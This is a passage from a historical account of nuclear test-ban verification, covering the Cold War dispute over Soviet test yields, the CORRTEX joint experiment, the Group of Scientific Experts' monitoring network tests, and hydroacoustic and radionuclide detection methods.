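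Critics on the other side thought the correction was too generous. *U.S. Can't Tell If Russia Cheats on Test Ban*, a newspaper column from about 1982, describes a secret change of method in 1978 that in effect doubled the permitted size of a test. The doubling is roughly right, since a correction of 0.2 cuts the estimated yield by a factor of about 1.8. According to the column, the Soviets then doubled the size of their explosions, which made intelligence experts suspect a leak. The largest magnitudes at Semipalatinsk did rise after 1976, from 5.8 to 6.2, but a Soviet programme that began cautiously and worked up to 150 kt would have produced the same rise without a leak.

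By 1986 the government had revised its position again. In May of that year Paul Richards, a Columbia University seismologist, told a House intelligence subcommittee that the government had recently adopted the main conclusion of Evernden's 1977 report. Censors removed some words from the testimony before releasing it. Evernden and Marsh give no figure for the new correction, and in August 1987 they wrote that the government was still moving towards the right one.

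### Talks on a total ban, 1977 to 1980

While the panel was revising its estimates, Carter pursued the comprehensive treaty he preferred. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened talks in 1977. *CTB Negotiations*, a confidential British background paper, describes the main American demand on verification, which Britain supported. The three governments would sign a separate verification agreement, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange prompt, continuous data from National Seismic Stations on their own territory. Each station would have a seismometer in a deep, narrow borehole in firm rock. These stations would have been far less intrusive than the staffed control posts planned in 1958. Officials were discussing a ban of only three years, and the British wanted good stations from the start so that they would gain experience before committing to a longer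 one.

The Soviet Union was more flexible about stations than about inspectors. The preface to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1977–1980, Volume XXVI* records that the Soviets refused on-site inspections, and that Britain objected to having several stations on its own soil. In 1979 the American delegation proposed building an early station in the Russian city of Obninsk without waiting for agreement on the rest of the network. The Soviets accepted in principle a few months later. By then the Soviet Union had intervened in Afghanistan, and the United States decided that its new controls on technology exports prevented it from supplying the equipment, so the station was never installed.

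The test-ban talks stopped in 1980. Sykes and Evernden (1982), in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, name verification as the main obstacle. The dispute over inspections supports this view, but the Obninsk station failed for a reason unrelated to seismology. In the autumn of 1980 the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of tests above 150 kt. The State Department's *Comprehensive Test Ban; Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, a list of documents from the talks, includes two White House meetings that September on a high-yield Soviet test. President Carter wanted a ban, so hostility to one cannot fully explain his officials' accusations.

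### The charge of cheating

Under President Reagan the accusation became a standing finding. A report to Congress in March 1987 stated that a number of Soviet tests were "a likely violation of legal obligations" under the treaty. The director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency repeated the finding in June 1988. Asked for the reasoning, he said the United States thought violations likely because it could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, a standard by which any treaty it could not monitor well would count as broken.

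The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, made a better case in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984). It argued that seismologists can compare the sizes of explosions at one site very accurately, even when they are unsure of the absolute yields. Most of the tests that seemed to exceed 150 kt had taken place in one area, Shagan River in East Kazakhstan, and the institute thought this strongly suggested violations. It also claimed that Carter had introduced the correction to avoid confronting the Soviet Union, so that tests which had looked like 300 kt no longer did. Seismologists can compare tests at one site accurately, but the comparison shows only which test was larger. An analyst still needs the correction to tell whether the largest exceeded 150 kt. If the correction was too small for Shagan River, the largest legal tests there would also have seemed to exceed the limit.

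Evernden and Marsh estimated the correction in several independent ways. Surface waves are largely unaffected by the bias, so they give a yield without a correction for the test site. For 33 Soviet explosions, the uncorrected P-wave yields were three to four times the surface-wave yields. Stress released from the rock can distort surface waves, but Evernden and Marsh reported that seismologists had found no sign of this in the large Soviet tests. The other main method used the timing of P-waves, because hot rock slows them as well as weakening them. Evernden derived a bias of 0.45 ± 0.02 from arrival times at a Semipalatinsk station, which Soviet bulletins had published for decades.

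American intelligence provided a check that didn't depend on seismology. It estimated the yields of the warheads on new Soviet missiles at 300 to 600 kt. With a correction of 0.2, the estimated yields of five large tests on Novaya Zemlya before the treaty took effect were 600 to 800 kt, a size for which the Soviets had no known warhead. With a correction of 0.35, they were 400 to 500 kt, within the range of the intelligence estimate.

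Even so, the largest Soviet tests after 1978 came out slightly above the limit, averaging 175 kt and ranging from 155 to 195 kt with a correction of 0.45. Evernden and Marsh thought that details of the geology or the formula would explain the excess, and that the Soviets would have gained nothing technically by testing at 175 kt instead of 150. By their formula, a correction of about 0.50 would bring the average down to 150 kt. The seismic evidence therefore ruled out the large violations that officials described, but not a small one.

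The Office of Technology Assessment's *Executive Summary* (1988) reached the same view from the statistics. About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kt, and so did about as many American tests when analysts applied the same methods. If a country tests several devices at exactly the limit, random error will put about half of the estimates above it. All the Soviet estimates were within the range expected if the true yields were 150 kt or less. Michael May, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote that its internal documents had also reported no evidence of Soviet cheating.

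### What a factor of two means

Officials also cited the uncertainty of American estimates, which was a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of the estimates for a 150 kt explosion would lie between 75 and 300 kt. In 1987 Robert Barker, an assistant to the Secretary of Defense, told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kt might therefore be as large as 300 kt, and that the Soviets could conduct such tests at least occasionally.

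Van der Vink and Paine answer that a 300 kt test would have less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kt or below, and an equal chance of being measured above 600 kt. A cheating state could not choose which of these happened. Their argument holds for random error, which varies from test to test. But part of the factor of two came from doubt about the correction, and that error would be the same for every test at a site. If the Americans had consistently underestimated Soviet yields, and the Soviets had known it, the Soviets could have safely tested above the limit. In fact the Americans overestimated Soviet yields, and the Soviet government learned this from the public accusations.

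Analysts could shrink the random error by combining independent measurements. If each of Z methods has an uncertainty factor of two, the combined factor is

F = 2^(1/√Z)

This gives a factor of 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three. For large tests, the three methods can be P-waves, surface waves and Lg waves, and most seismologists thought that using them would bring the factor at the Soviet site close to 1.5. They expected to reach 1.3, the figure for Nevada, if they could also use explosions of known yield to remove the systematic error. Officials kept citing a factor of two because the government had not formally adopted the combined method.

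### Private scientists at the Soviet test site

Seismologists needed recordings from inside the Soviet Union, and a private organisation got them first. In August 1985 the Soviet Union, under its new leader Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped testing and invited the United States to do the same, but the Reagan administration declined. *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the project by Amramina and Pilipenko, dates the agreement that led to the recordings to 28 May 1986. Adrian DeWind signed it in Moscow for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov signed for the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

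According to the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts*, the agreement allowed American scientists to run three seismic stations within 200 km of the Semipalatinsk test site, while Soviet scientists would take part in matching stations around the Nevada site. One of the Americans told the newspaper that the Soviets probably had reasons beyond science, but that the experiments would be valuable anyway. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, by Berger, Brune and colleagues, reports that the team set up its first station on 9 July, six weeks after the signing.

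When the Soviet Union prepared to resume nuclear testing in February 1987, it told the Americans to switch off the equipment at the stations for at least three days, according to NZPA-AP's *Soviets to resume N-testing*. The scientists could still record chemical explosions of known size. An explosion of only 0.01 kt showed clearly at a station 255 km away, which helped them measure how well the local rock carries seismic waves.

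The project also weakened the claim that the Soviet Union would never accept foreign instruments. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install twelve stations in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets seemed willing. The White House refused, while a Defense Department witness complained that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. In April 1988 IRIS, a consortium of American universities, agreed with the Soviet Academy on a permanent joint network, with about twenty stations planned.

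### CORRTEX and the Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields at the test site itself. Its method, CORRTEX, uses an electrical cable in a hole drilled about ten metres from the nuclear device. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and a recorder on the surface measures how fast the cable shortens. Analysts calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock.

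CORRTEX does not depend on how seismic waves travel through the mantle, so it avoids the bias that had caused the dispute. In August 1986 the administration predicted, from four experiments in Nevada, an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for Soviet tests above 50 kt in rock types familiar to Americans. Van der Vink and Paine list sources of error that the administration seldom mentioned. A one-metre error in the distance between device and cable changes the estimate for a 150 kt test by about 50 kt. The estimate also depends on which stretch of data analysts use. For Piledriver, a 62 kt American test in granite, 4.5 milliseconds of data gave an average of 110 kt, and a shorter stretch gave 60 kt. Analysts knew which stretch to use because they had tested in granite before.

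The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that well-calibrated seismic methods could do about as well as CORRTEX, without requiring foreigners at the test site for every explosion. It suggested using CORRTEX once or twice to establish the yields of calibration explosions, and then relying on seismographs. CORRTEX also could not be used on secret tests, because technicians have to drill the hole and lay the cable beforehand, so relying on it would leave a country no better prepared to monitor a total ban.

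Some officials liked it for that reason. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post in the Defense Department, wrote in 1988 that those who hoped to slow progress towards a ban regarded the method's limitations "as virtues". Gaffney opposed a ban himself, so his statement is stronger evidence than the same charge from a ban's supporters. Van der Vink and Paine build much of their case on it, arguing that opponents of a ban misrepresented the uncertainties so that testing could continue. They were not neutral, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council and van der Vink for IRIS, and both organisations had seismic stations in the Soviet Union. Their argument explains well why the twelve stations were refused and how the factor of two was used. It explains less well how the error began, because the panel settled on the low correction in 1977, under a president who wanted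 a ban, and apparently out of scientific caution.

In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try CORRTEX on each other's tests in the Joint Verification Experiment. The American explosion, Kearsarge, came first, and several dozen Soviet scientists went to Nevada to watch. The press reported that CORRTEX had measured it at 155 to 163 kt, above the 150 kt limit that the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking. The American negotiator Paul Robinson said that the true yield was clearly below 150 kt. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismographs had measured 140 kt, the planned yield. An error of that size was within CORRTEX's stated uncertainty. The result showed that an estimate slightly above 150 kt, whether from CORRTEX or from seismographs, is weak evidence of a violation.

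The Soviet explosion followed on 14 September 1988. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) estimated its yield at 113 kt from surface and body waves, using calibration curves that seismologists had derived before the test. The American government refused to publish the Soviet data from the experiment, although the Soviet Union had reportedly given permission.

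In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of many earlier explosions at Semipalatinsk. For four of them, Norwegian measurements of the Lg wave matched the published yields to within 30 per cent, the same margin the administration claimed for CORRTEX. *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* found that adding the published yields hardly changed its formula for the site. The largest Shagan River explosions that Ringdal checked against the list date from 1972, before the treaty, so these figures bear only indirectly on the disputed tests, but they show that Western seismologists had calibrated the site correctly without Soviet help. In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the words "likely violation" and reported that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit.

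### Ratification

The two governments wrote new verification protocols for both treaties. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the protocols provided for both seismic monitoring and on-site measurement of weapon tests with a planned yield above 50 kt. Neither side in the American debate won outright, since the government got CORRTEX and the seismologists got seismic stations and calibration data.

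The Senate consented to ratification unanimously on 25 September 1990, in a resolution that supported both continued testing and negotiations towards a total ban. The Bush administration said it would need a period of experience with the treaties before it considered further limits, but did not say how long. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than sixteen years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, so no Soviet explosion was ever measured under the new protocol.

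## 1976 to 1996: the Group of Scientific Experts builds and tests a network

The dispute over Soviet yields concerned a treaty that permitted testing. Verifying a total ban would require a worldwide network that could detect and locate much smaller explosions. No government was negotiating such a ban after the three-power talks stopped in 1980, but seismologists from both sides of the Cold War designed and tested the network anyway, in a group that began work in Geneva in 1976. Negotiations on a treaty that could use the network opened in 1994, about eighteen years after the group started.

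### A standing group with a narrow task

The idea came from Sweden, where Dahlman and Israelsson had lost faith in occasional meetings after the inconclusive one of 1973. In March 1976 the Swedish government gave the Geneva disarmament conference a paper on international monitoring that included an example of a station network. Norway, Britain, Japan, Canada and the United States submitted papers the following month, according to Console. On 22 July the conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) to study how countries could work together to detect seismic events and identify their causes.

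The conference asked the group to specify a monitoring system made up of a global network of existing and planned stations, channels for exchanging their data quickly, and centres to process the data, and to work out what the centres would cost. The group did not have to decide how small an explosion the system must detect, the question that Washington had left to its delegation in 1958.

Sixteen countries attended the group's first session, from 2 to 6 August 1976. Romania was the only Warsaw Pact member there, and Britain did not attend. By August 1977, 27 countries had taken part, including Britain, the Soviet Union and most of the Soviet Union's allies. The Soviet experts included Ivan Passechnik, who had worked on the 1969 SIPRI study. China was attending by 1986. Ulf Ericsson of Sweden chaired the group until his death in 1982, and Dahlman succeeded him. Frode Ringdal of Norway was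 its scientific secretary for all twenty years.

According to North and Stead's *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*, the group had to agree unanimously on every report, procedure and data format.

Members disagreed about how closely their work should be tied to a treaty. In March 1986 the group told the Conference on Disarmament (1986) that some delegations considered its work "organically linked" to progress on a ban and wanted its future plans to reflect this. Others answered that such matters were outside the group's technical responsibilities. Keeping the work separate from a treaty meant that a government that did not want a ban could still send seismologists. In June 1985 President Reagan sent a letter of congratulation for the opening of NORESS, the Norwegian array, and two months later his administration declined to join the Soviet moratorium on testing.

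### Measurements by telex

The group presented its first design in March 1978. More than fifty seismic stations would report to international data centres, which would combine the reports, locate events and send the results to every participating state.

The stations would supply two kinds of data. For Level I data, an analyst at the station would read the day's recordings by eye and note when each wave arrived, how large it was and how fast the ground oscillated. A typical station would report ten or more signals a day. Level II data were the recordings themselves, which a station would send only on request, for events of particular interest.

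The group had to limit its data because the available communications were slow. It planned to use the telex-based network through which the World Meteorological Organization, a United Nations agency, exchanges weather observations. Telex carried about 80 bits a second, by Console's figure, which was easily enough for a few numbers about each signal. A seismometer that measures ground motion in three directions twenty times a second, with 24 bits for each measurement, produces 1,440 bits a second, eighteen times what telex could carry.

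The drawback was that the centres depended on what analysts at the stations had noticed. If nobody reported a weak signal, a centre had little reason to ask for the recording.

After some small trials, the group ran three large tests, each called a Group of Scientific Experts Technical Test (GSETT). In the third, primary stations sent recordings to the data centre continuously, and auxiliary stations sent them on request.

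| | GSETT-1 | GSETT-2 | GSETT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | January 1995 to February 2000 |
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 45 by January 1996 |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | 42 primary and 85 auxiliary by January 1996, against a plan of 58 and 93 |
| Data | Measurements | Measurements and recordings of selected signals | Continuous recordings from primary stations, others on request |
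| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia | The same three and Canberra | Arlington |

GSETT-1 tested whether the weather network could carry seismic measurements. The network carried them without distortion in many parts of the world, and most of the group's procedures worked. But the test showed that stations needed better equipment and more uniform practices. The group then took more than nineteen months to agree on what it had learned. In March 1986 it told the conference that heavy redrafting had kept it from finishing the report, which is dated 31 July. The consensus rule probably caused part of the delay.

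### Full recordings and four centres

Until the mid-1980s the Soviet Union and its allies wanted the group to move in small steps, according to Ringdal and colleagues. In July 1986, the month American scientists set up their first station near Semipalatinsk, the Soviet ambassador Victor Israelyan told the conference that exchanging full recordings would make the system much more effective. Soviet experts also began to attend technical workshops outside Geneva, which they had avoided for years. One of them, Viktor Mikhailov, later Russia's minister of atomic energy, visited the Norwegian arrays in May 1987, where a Norwegian diplomat heard him call the NORESS demonstration "amazing".

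The group now redesigned the system around the exchange of recordings. Under its new plan, published in March 1989, each government would run a national data centre to collect and pass on data from its stations. Stations would have to meet agreed technical standards, and several international centres would analyse the same data and reconcile their results.

GSETT-2 tested this plan. In February 1991, after a trial with 24 countries, the group told the Conference on Disarmament (1991) that it regretted how few South American and African countries were taking part. Finland was helping Zambia to join, and Austria was helping Peru. The group decided not to delay the test any further.

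The test covered 42 consecutive days of data, and more than 100 people worked at the national centres. Communications mostly worked well. A satellite link between Moscow and Washington, installed a week after the start, completed the connections between the four international centres, and less than 2 per cent of 36,000 messages contained format errors. But the telex-based weather network handled full recordings only moderately well.

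The seismological results were much weaker, as the group reported to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) that August. The stations sent about 65,000 measurements of arriving waves, and a fifth of them came late. More than half could not be matched to any event. About half the stations were in or near Europe, so the network recorded many quarry blasts and rock bursts in mines there, while its coverage of Africa and South America was sparse. It located even larger earthquakes badly, scattering them well away from the boundaries between the Earth's plates, where most earthquakes occur. The final bulletins were due within seven days but usually arrived a day or two late, and in a few cases at least fifteen days late.

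The four centres' event lists also differed. Only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins were on all four lists, and another 40 per cent were on two or fewer. The centres took turns merging the lists, which North and Stead describe as a very complex task. They cite the merging as a major reason for the conclusion that one centre would be preferable.

The group had made little progress on identification, although this had been part of its task since 1976. Its 1991 report acknowledged that it had not yet addressed how to tell explosions from earthquakes, a matter "of crucial importance" to states checking compliance with a ban. By then it had a common set of recordings it could use to start that work.

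### One centre in Virginia

GSETT-2 also showed why continuous data would be useful. When the international centres examined recordings they had requested from stations, they found several hundred usable signals that the stations had not reported. A centre that received a station's full recordings could search for such signals itself. Some governments had long objected to sending continuous recordings in real time, but North and Stead write that the political changes of the early 1990s removed these objections.

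The United States offered to host the single centre in Arlington, Virginia, and the group accepted. This prototype International Data Center had about 50 full-time employees and cost an estimated $30 million a year. Even adjusted for inflation, that was more than ARPA spent on all its seismic research in 1979. ARPA paid for the centre's development, and other countries sent scientists to work there.

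The centre started in May 1993 with two analysts working two days a week on data from northern Europe. The network became global in February 1994. The centre began full operation on 1 January 1995, with nine to twelve analysts and a reviewed bulletin within 48 hours of the end of each day.

The centre's hardest technical problem was association, the matching of signals from different stations to one event. The usual method starts from a trial location and searches for signals that fit it, so the number of combinations grows quickly as more signals arrive. In October 1994 the centre's program had trouble handling the volume of data from a magnitude 8.2 earthquake in the Kuril Islands. In March 1996 the centre replaced it with a program based on generalized beamforming, a method that Ringdal and Kværna had developed in Norway. The computer covers the Earth with a grid of points, 2,562 in one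 version. For each point and each possible starting time, it calculates when waves from an event there would reach each station and counts the stations that recorded a signal at the right moment. When the count passes a threshold, it declares an event.

The automatic lists still needed a lot of human work. Analysts rejected about half of the events the computer proposed, and the computer had missed about a tenth of the events in the final bulletins. In May 1996 two teams analysed the same data independently, and their bulletins differed mainly in events close to the smallest size the network could detect. The four centres had disagreed much more in 1991, although the network and the methods had also changed by 1996.

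In NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), written after the first year, Ringdal acknowledged that reaching the planned participation had been harder and had taken much longer than expected. The network had 42 of its planned 58 primary stations in January 1996, and only 43 by early 2000. Ringdal found that the network achieved the theoretical detection threshold in regions with good coverage. But seismologists still had to calibrate much of the world before it could locate events to within 1,000 square kilometres on every continent, the accuracy that the treaty's inspections would require.

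A database fault at the centre in May 1995 stopped the bulletins for seven days, the only gap in five years. Another fault in 1997 lasted four days, but the centre still produced a bulletin for every day. From June 1996 the analysts processed seven days of data in a five-day working week, so some bulletins took up to 120 hours.

By February 2000 the reviewed bulletins contained 99,212 events, or about 53 a day. The bulletins also helped ordinary earthquake research. When the US Geological Survey began using the centre's measurements in 1995, the number of earthquakes with a body-wave magnitude in its own bulletin rose sharply.

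GSETT-3 ran alongside the treaty negotiations and continued after them. In March 1994 members of the group presented their plans for the test to the negotiators, who later drew on it when they chose the treaty's stations. The group held its last session in August 1996. Mykkeltveit and Baadshaug (1996) report that the operators changed the test network on 1 October to match the treaty's seismic network. On 20 February 2000 the treaty organisation's own data centre in Vienna took over the bulletins. The United States gave it the software in a series of releases, the last early in 2002. Ringdal and colleagues write that the Virginia centre closed in March 2000, but North and Stead, who worked there, expected it to keep processing data for tests until the transfer was complete.

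### Why the group lasted, and what the early years were worth

In 2020 Dahlman, Ringdal and two colleagues described what they thought had made the group succeed. They mainly credited scientists and scientific institutions in many countries, which had contributed large resources. They also credited the conference for giving the group long mandates and letting it choose its own leaders and manage its own work, and they noted that the group's official status connected it to the diplomats who would negotiate a treaty.

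Dahlman had chaired the group for thirteen years, so he is partly assessing his own work, but the conference's records support the point about mandates. The group was still working in August 1991 under the mandate it had received in August 1979, so it did not have to justify its existence every year.

The group's independence was limited because each session needed the conference's approval and the consensus rule let any government block a proposal. The Soviet Union preferred small steps, which slowed the move to full recordings until 1986, and the experts could do little about it.

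Relying on national money left the network dense in Europe, where countries could pay for stations, and sparse in Africa and South America. It also made the work depend on decisions by individual governments. In November 1993, a month before the Geneva conference agreed on a mandate to negotiate a ban, the US Congress told ARPA to stop concentrating on developing and running seismic arrays. Ringdal and colleagues explain that the technology now seemed mature enough for other agencies to take over. Their institute, which operated the arrays in Norway, asked the Norwegian foreign ministry for ten million kroner a year and was refused. It got 2.1 million for 1995 through a programme on nuclear safety in the far north.

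The link to the diplomats clearly mattered once talks began. Under the negotiating mandate, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, negotiators were to take the group's work into account. Others have since wanted a similar group for nuclear disarmament, and the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019) describes consultations on one by VERTIC, which studies treaty verification. Woo and Hoell, in *Leveraging the CTBT's verification provisions for promoting entry-into-force*, credit the experts with keeping the idea of a test ban alive when governments lacked the will to pursue one, though they add that the work moved "in fits and starts". Woo and Hoell were not members of the group, but they too want a new one for disarmament, so they have a reason to stress the original group's success.

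The conditions that Dahlman and colleagues name cannot fully explain the group's progress. The group had a long mandate, national funding and a place at the conference both in the early 1980s, when it advanced slowly, and after 1986, when it advanced quickly. The main change was in Soviet policy. One successful group is also too little evidence to establish which of the conditions were necessary.

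The contribution of the first ten years is harder to judge. Ringdal and colleagues argue that the design of 1978 became the basis of the treaty's monitoring system, and its main elements did survive: a network of stations, fast communications and international processing. But by 1995 the system no longer used readings by eye, telex messages or multiple centres. The Virginia centre went from its first trials to daily operation in less than two years, which suggests that a group founded in the late 1980s might have been ready almost as soon.

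But the Virginia centre could draw on national centres whose staff had practised in 1991, and on people who had worked together for years. Ringdal and colleagues recall that the group settled most questions about GSETT-3 easily, and they credit the trust its members had built up. In 1959, by contrast, Soviet and American scientists could not even agree on which seismograph readings to use. The end of the Cold War also made agreement easier, so the early meetings deserve only part of the credit.

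## 1945 to 1996: underwater sound, radioactive particles and infrasound

The Group of Scientific Experts designed a network for seismic waves. But a total ban also covers explosions in the sea and the air, and seismic waves alone can't prove that an underground explosion was nuclear. The treaty's monitoring system therefore also needed hydrophones, samplers for radioactive debris and instruments that record infrasound. The experts at Geneva in 1958 had found few problems with these methods. Over the next four decades, the US Navy developed underwater listening to find submarines, and the Air Force collected debris to study foreign bombs. Infrasound lost its main user when testing went underground, and by 1996 it was the least prepared of the three.

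### The deep sound channel

Sound travels faster in warmer water and under higher pressure. In most of the ocean, the water cools with depth, which slows sound until the rising pressure speeds it up again. The depth at which sound travels slowest is about 1.5 km near the equator and becomes shallower towards the poles, where it reaches the surface.

Sound bends towards water in which it travels more slowly. Sound released near the depth where it travels slowest therefore curves back whenever it strays up or down, and it can cross an ocean in this channel without being scattered by the surface or the seabed. Sound in the channel spreads mainly sideways, over an area that grows in proportion to the distance, so at ten times the distance it is ten times less intense. If it spread equally in all directions, the area would grow with the square of the distance and the sound would be a hundred times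 less intense. Water also absorbs very little low-frequency sound. According to the National Research Council, hydrophones easily detect 1 kg of TNT exploded in the channel from several thousand kilometres away.

The geophysicists Maurice Ewing and J. Worzel tested the theory in the spring of 1944. They hung a hydrophone from the research ship Saluda while a second ship, up to 900 miles away, dropped 4-pound charges set to explode deep in the ocean, according to *History of the SOFAR Channel* on DOSITS, an educational website about sound in the sea. The hydrophone picked up a series of pulses that built to a climax. Soviet scientists discovered the channel at almost the same time, according to WHYY's *Long distance listening*.

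### Listening for submarines

By early 1950 the US Navy was worried about Soviet submarines based on German wartime designs. At secret meetings on the problem, Frederick Hunt, who had run Harvard's underwater sound laboratory during the war, proposed using the sound channel to hear submarines from hundreds of miles away (DOSITS's *The Cold War*). Late that year the Office of Naval Research had Bell Labs start work on a network of seabed hydrophones, the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), according to an *Executive Summary* in the Naval Submarine League's archive. The Navy began installing it in the mid-1950s, with cables to shore stations. Its arrays could detect a source of less than one watt several hundred kilometres away.

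The National Research Council wrote in 1997 that underwater acoustics was well advanced, "primarily as a result of investments in Anti-Submarine warfare", but did not estimate the Navy's share. Test-monitoring researchers benefited from the physics, the instruments and some of the recordings. In the 1960s, the Navy sank ships with explosives and set off a line of charges across the Aleutian Islands. Three decades later, as *The Hydroacoustic Component of an International Monitoring System* (1995) describes, researchers used hydrophone records of these explosions to study how the seabed would block signals travelling to the planned treaty network.

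A companion paper with the same title, *The Hydroacoustic Component of an International Monitoring System*, reports that analysts could separate explosions from earthquakes with high confidence, partly by looking for a bubble pulse. A deep underwater explosion makes a bubble of hot gas. The moving water carries the expansion too far, so the surrounding pressure squeezes the bubble until the gas pushes outwards again. Each cycle sends out a weaker pulse than the last. For a 1 kt explosion at 1,000 m, the pulses come about 0.7 seconds apart. Earthquakes produce no bubble pulse, but neither do explosions so shallow that their gas bursts through the surface.

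These tests used chemical explosions. The National Research Council found that no good recordings of underwater nuclear explosions existed, so scientists could check their formulas for nuclear yields only by calculation.

### What a handful of hydrophones can and cannot do

Sound from a 1 kt explosion in the channel is so strong that a few stations can cover most of the deep ocean. The National Research Council calculated that the signal would be at least 50 decibels above the background at global distances, even with noise from heavy shipping, while reliable detection needs only about 10 decibels. Fifty decibels is a factor of 100,000 in intensity, far more than seismologists could expect from a small explosion on land. The planned network had six hydrophone stations, and five seismic stations on islands to pick up sound that comes ashore.

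Locating an explosion is harder. Without help from other methods, analysts need signals at three hydrophone stations, and islands, underwater mountains and continents block many of the paths. Each planned hydrophone station had a single sensor, which cannot measure the direction a sound comes from. In busy shipping areas, the area of uncertainty could be far larger than the 1,000 square kilometres allowed for an on-site inspection on land. Analysts would also have to sort through several thousand earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more under the oceans each year. The council expected the false-alarm rate to be prohibitive, and concluded that the network on its own would have "extremely limited detection and location capabilities".

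This judgment is harsher than the 50-decibel figure suggests because it also covers shallow water, polar seas and explosions above the surface. In the Antarctic Ocean the channel lies at the surface, so the sound scatters off the waves and the seabed. A 1 kt explosion 1 km above the sea would put only as much sound into the channel as 10 to 50 kg of explosive at depth. Airguns used in oil prospecting produce a comparable signal, and a state could hide the sound with fairly simple jamming.

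The council suggested adding one or two hydrophones a few kilometres apart at each station, which would show the direction of a sound at little extra cost. It said this could be done without giving the network the ability to track submarines. Navies presumably did not want the network to have that ability, so the Navy's interest may have limited the treaty network as well as helped it, though the council does not say so.

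### Debris from the first Soviet bomb

In September 1947 General Eisenhower ordered the Army Air Forces to find ways of detecting nuclear explosions anywhere in the world. *Listening for a Boom You Can't Hear* (Blom and Bishop, 2024) explains that he chose the airmen because the work would involve collecting radioactive debris from the atmosphere. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949, and a modified B-29 bomber collected debris from it. The detection came about two years after Eisenhower's order, a much shorter lead time than for any seismic method in this history. It helped that the Americans were watching a single country and the explosion was not hidden underground.

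Aircraft could not sample the air over the whole globe, so the Air Force also developed seismic, infrasonic and underwater methods, partly to work out where to send the aircraft.

Debris provides proof of a nuclear explosion because splitting uranium or plutonium atoms creates radioactive isotopes (forms of an element that differ in mass) in characteristic proportions. Some last only hours. A bomb makes them all in an instant, while a reactor makes them over months, during which the short-lived ones decay and the long-lived ones build up. Analysts can therefore use the proportions in a sample to tell whether it came from a bomb or a reactor.

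The amount of debris that can be collected depends on where the bomb explodes. The National Research Council gives ranges for the share of the radioactive particles and gases that enters the atmosphere, but calls these ranges considerably uncertain.

| Place of explosion | Particles released | Noble gases released |
|---|---|---|
| Lower atmosphere | 90–100% | 100% |
| Lower atmosphere, in heavy rain | 1–10% | 1–10% |
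| Ground surface | 15–50% | 20–50% |
| Underground, less than about 70 m deep | 0–15% | 0.06–15% |
| Underground, fully contained | 0% | 0–0.1% |
| Under water, less than 300 m deep | 1–6% | 1–40% |
| Under water, deeper than 300 m | 0–1% | 0.002–1% |

A 1 kt explosion must be more than about 100 m deep for the rock to contain it. The required depth grows with the cube root of the yield, so 150 kt needs about 530 m. Most of the debris then stays in the molten rock. Noble gases such as xenon do not react with the rock and can escape through cracks, and rain does not wash them out of the air. With good containment, even these gases may take weeks or months to emerge, by which time the xenon may have decayed too far to detect.

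The technology for detecting radioactive particles was mature by 1996. A pump draws air through a filter, and a germanium detector measures the gamma rays from the particles caught. The National Research Council worried mainly about running this equipment in remote places, because the detector must stay very cold and takes many hours to recover from a power cut. Debris also arrives late, and analysts trace it back to its source with weather models, which needed improvement for periods longer than five days. Aircraft could collect fresher samples, as in 1949, but the negotiators had dropped airborne sampling from the international system because of its cost.

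### Dating an explosion from its xenon

Analysts looking for a contained test measure four forms of xenon. Their half-lives, the time in which half the atoms decay, are 9.1 hours for xenon-135, 2.2 days for xenon-133m, 5.2 days for xenon-133 and 11.9 days for xenon-131m. The letter m marks a nucleus with extra energy. The ratio R between the radioactivity of a shorter-lived and a longer-lived isotope falls at a known rate:

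R(t) = R(0) × 2^(−t/T), where 1/T = 1/T₁ − 1/T₂

Here t is the time since the explosion, and T₁ and T₂ are the shorter and longer half-lives. For xenon-135 and xenon-133, T is 9.8 hours. *Automatic Radioxenon Analyzer for CTBT Monitoring* (Bowyer, Abel and colleagues, 1996) calculates that this ratio starts at about 640 for a uranium bomb and 390 for a plutonium bomb. If a station measures a ratio of 5 in gas from a uranium bomb, the ratio has fallen by a factor of 128, or seven halvings, so the gas is about 69 hours old.

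This works only if the xenon escaped within minutes, because other fission products, chiefly iodine, keep decaying into xenon. Bowyer and colleagues calculate that if the gas stays mixed with them, the ratio is 10.5 after only 20 hours, but the simple formula would give 58 hours for that ratio. A seismic record of the time of the explosion removes this ambiguity, and may also let analysts judge whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium.

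Nuclear reactors also leak xenon, mostly xenon-133. Reactor buildings usually hold the gas long enough for most of the xenon-135 to decay. Bowyer and colleagues calculated that the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 could distinguish a bomb from a reactor for four or five days, and the ratio of xenon-133m to xenon-133 for 10 to 15 days. Wind may take that long to carry the gas to a station, and after five days only about one ten-thousandth of the original xenon-135 remains.

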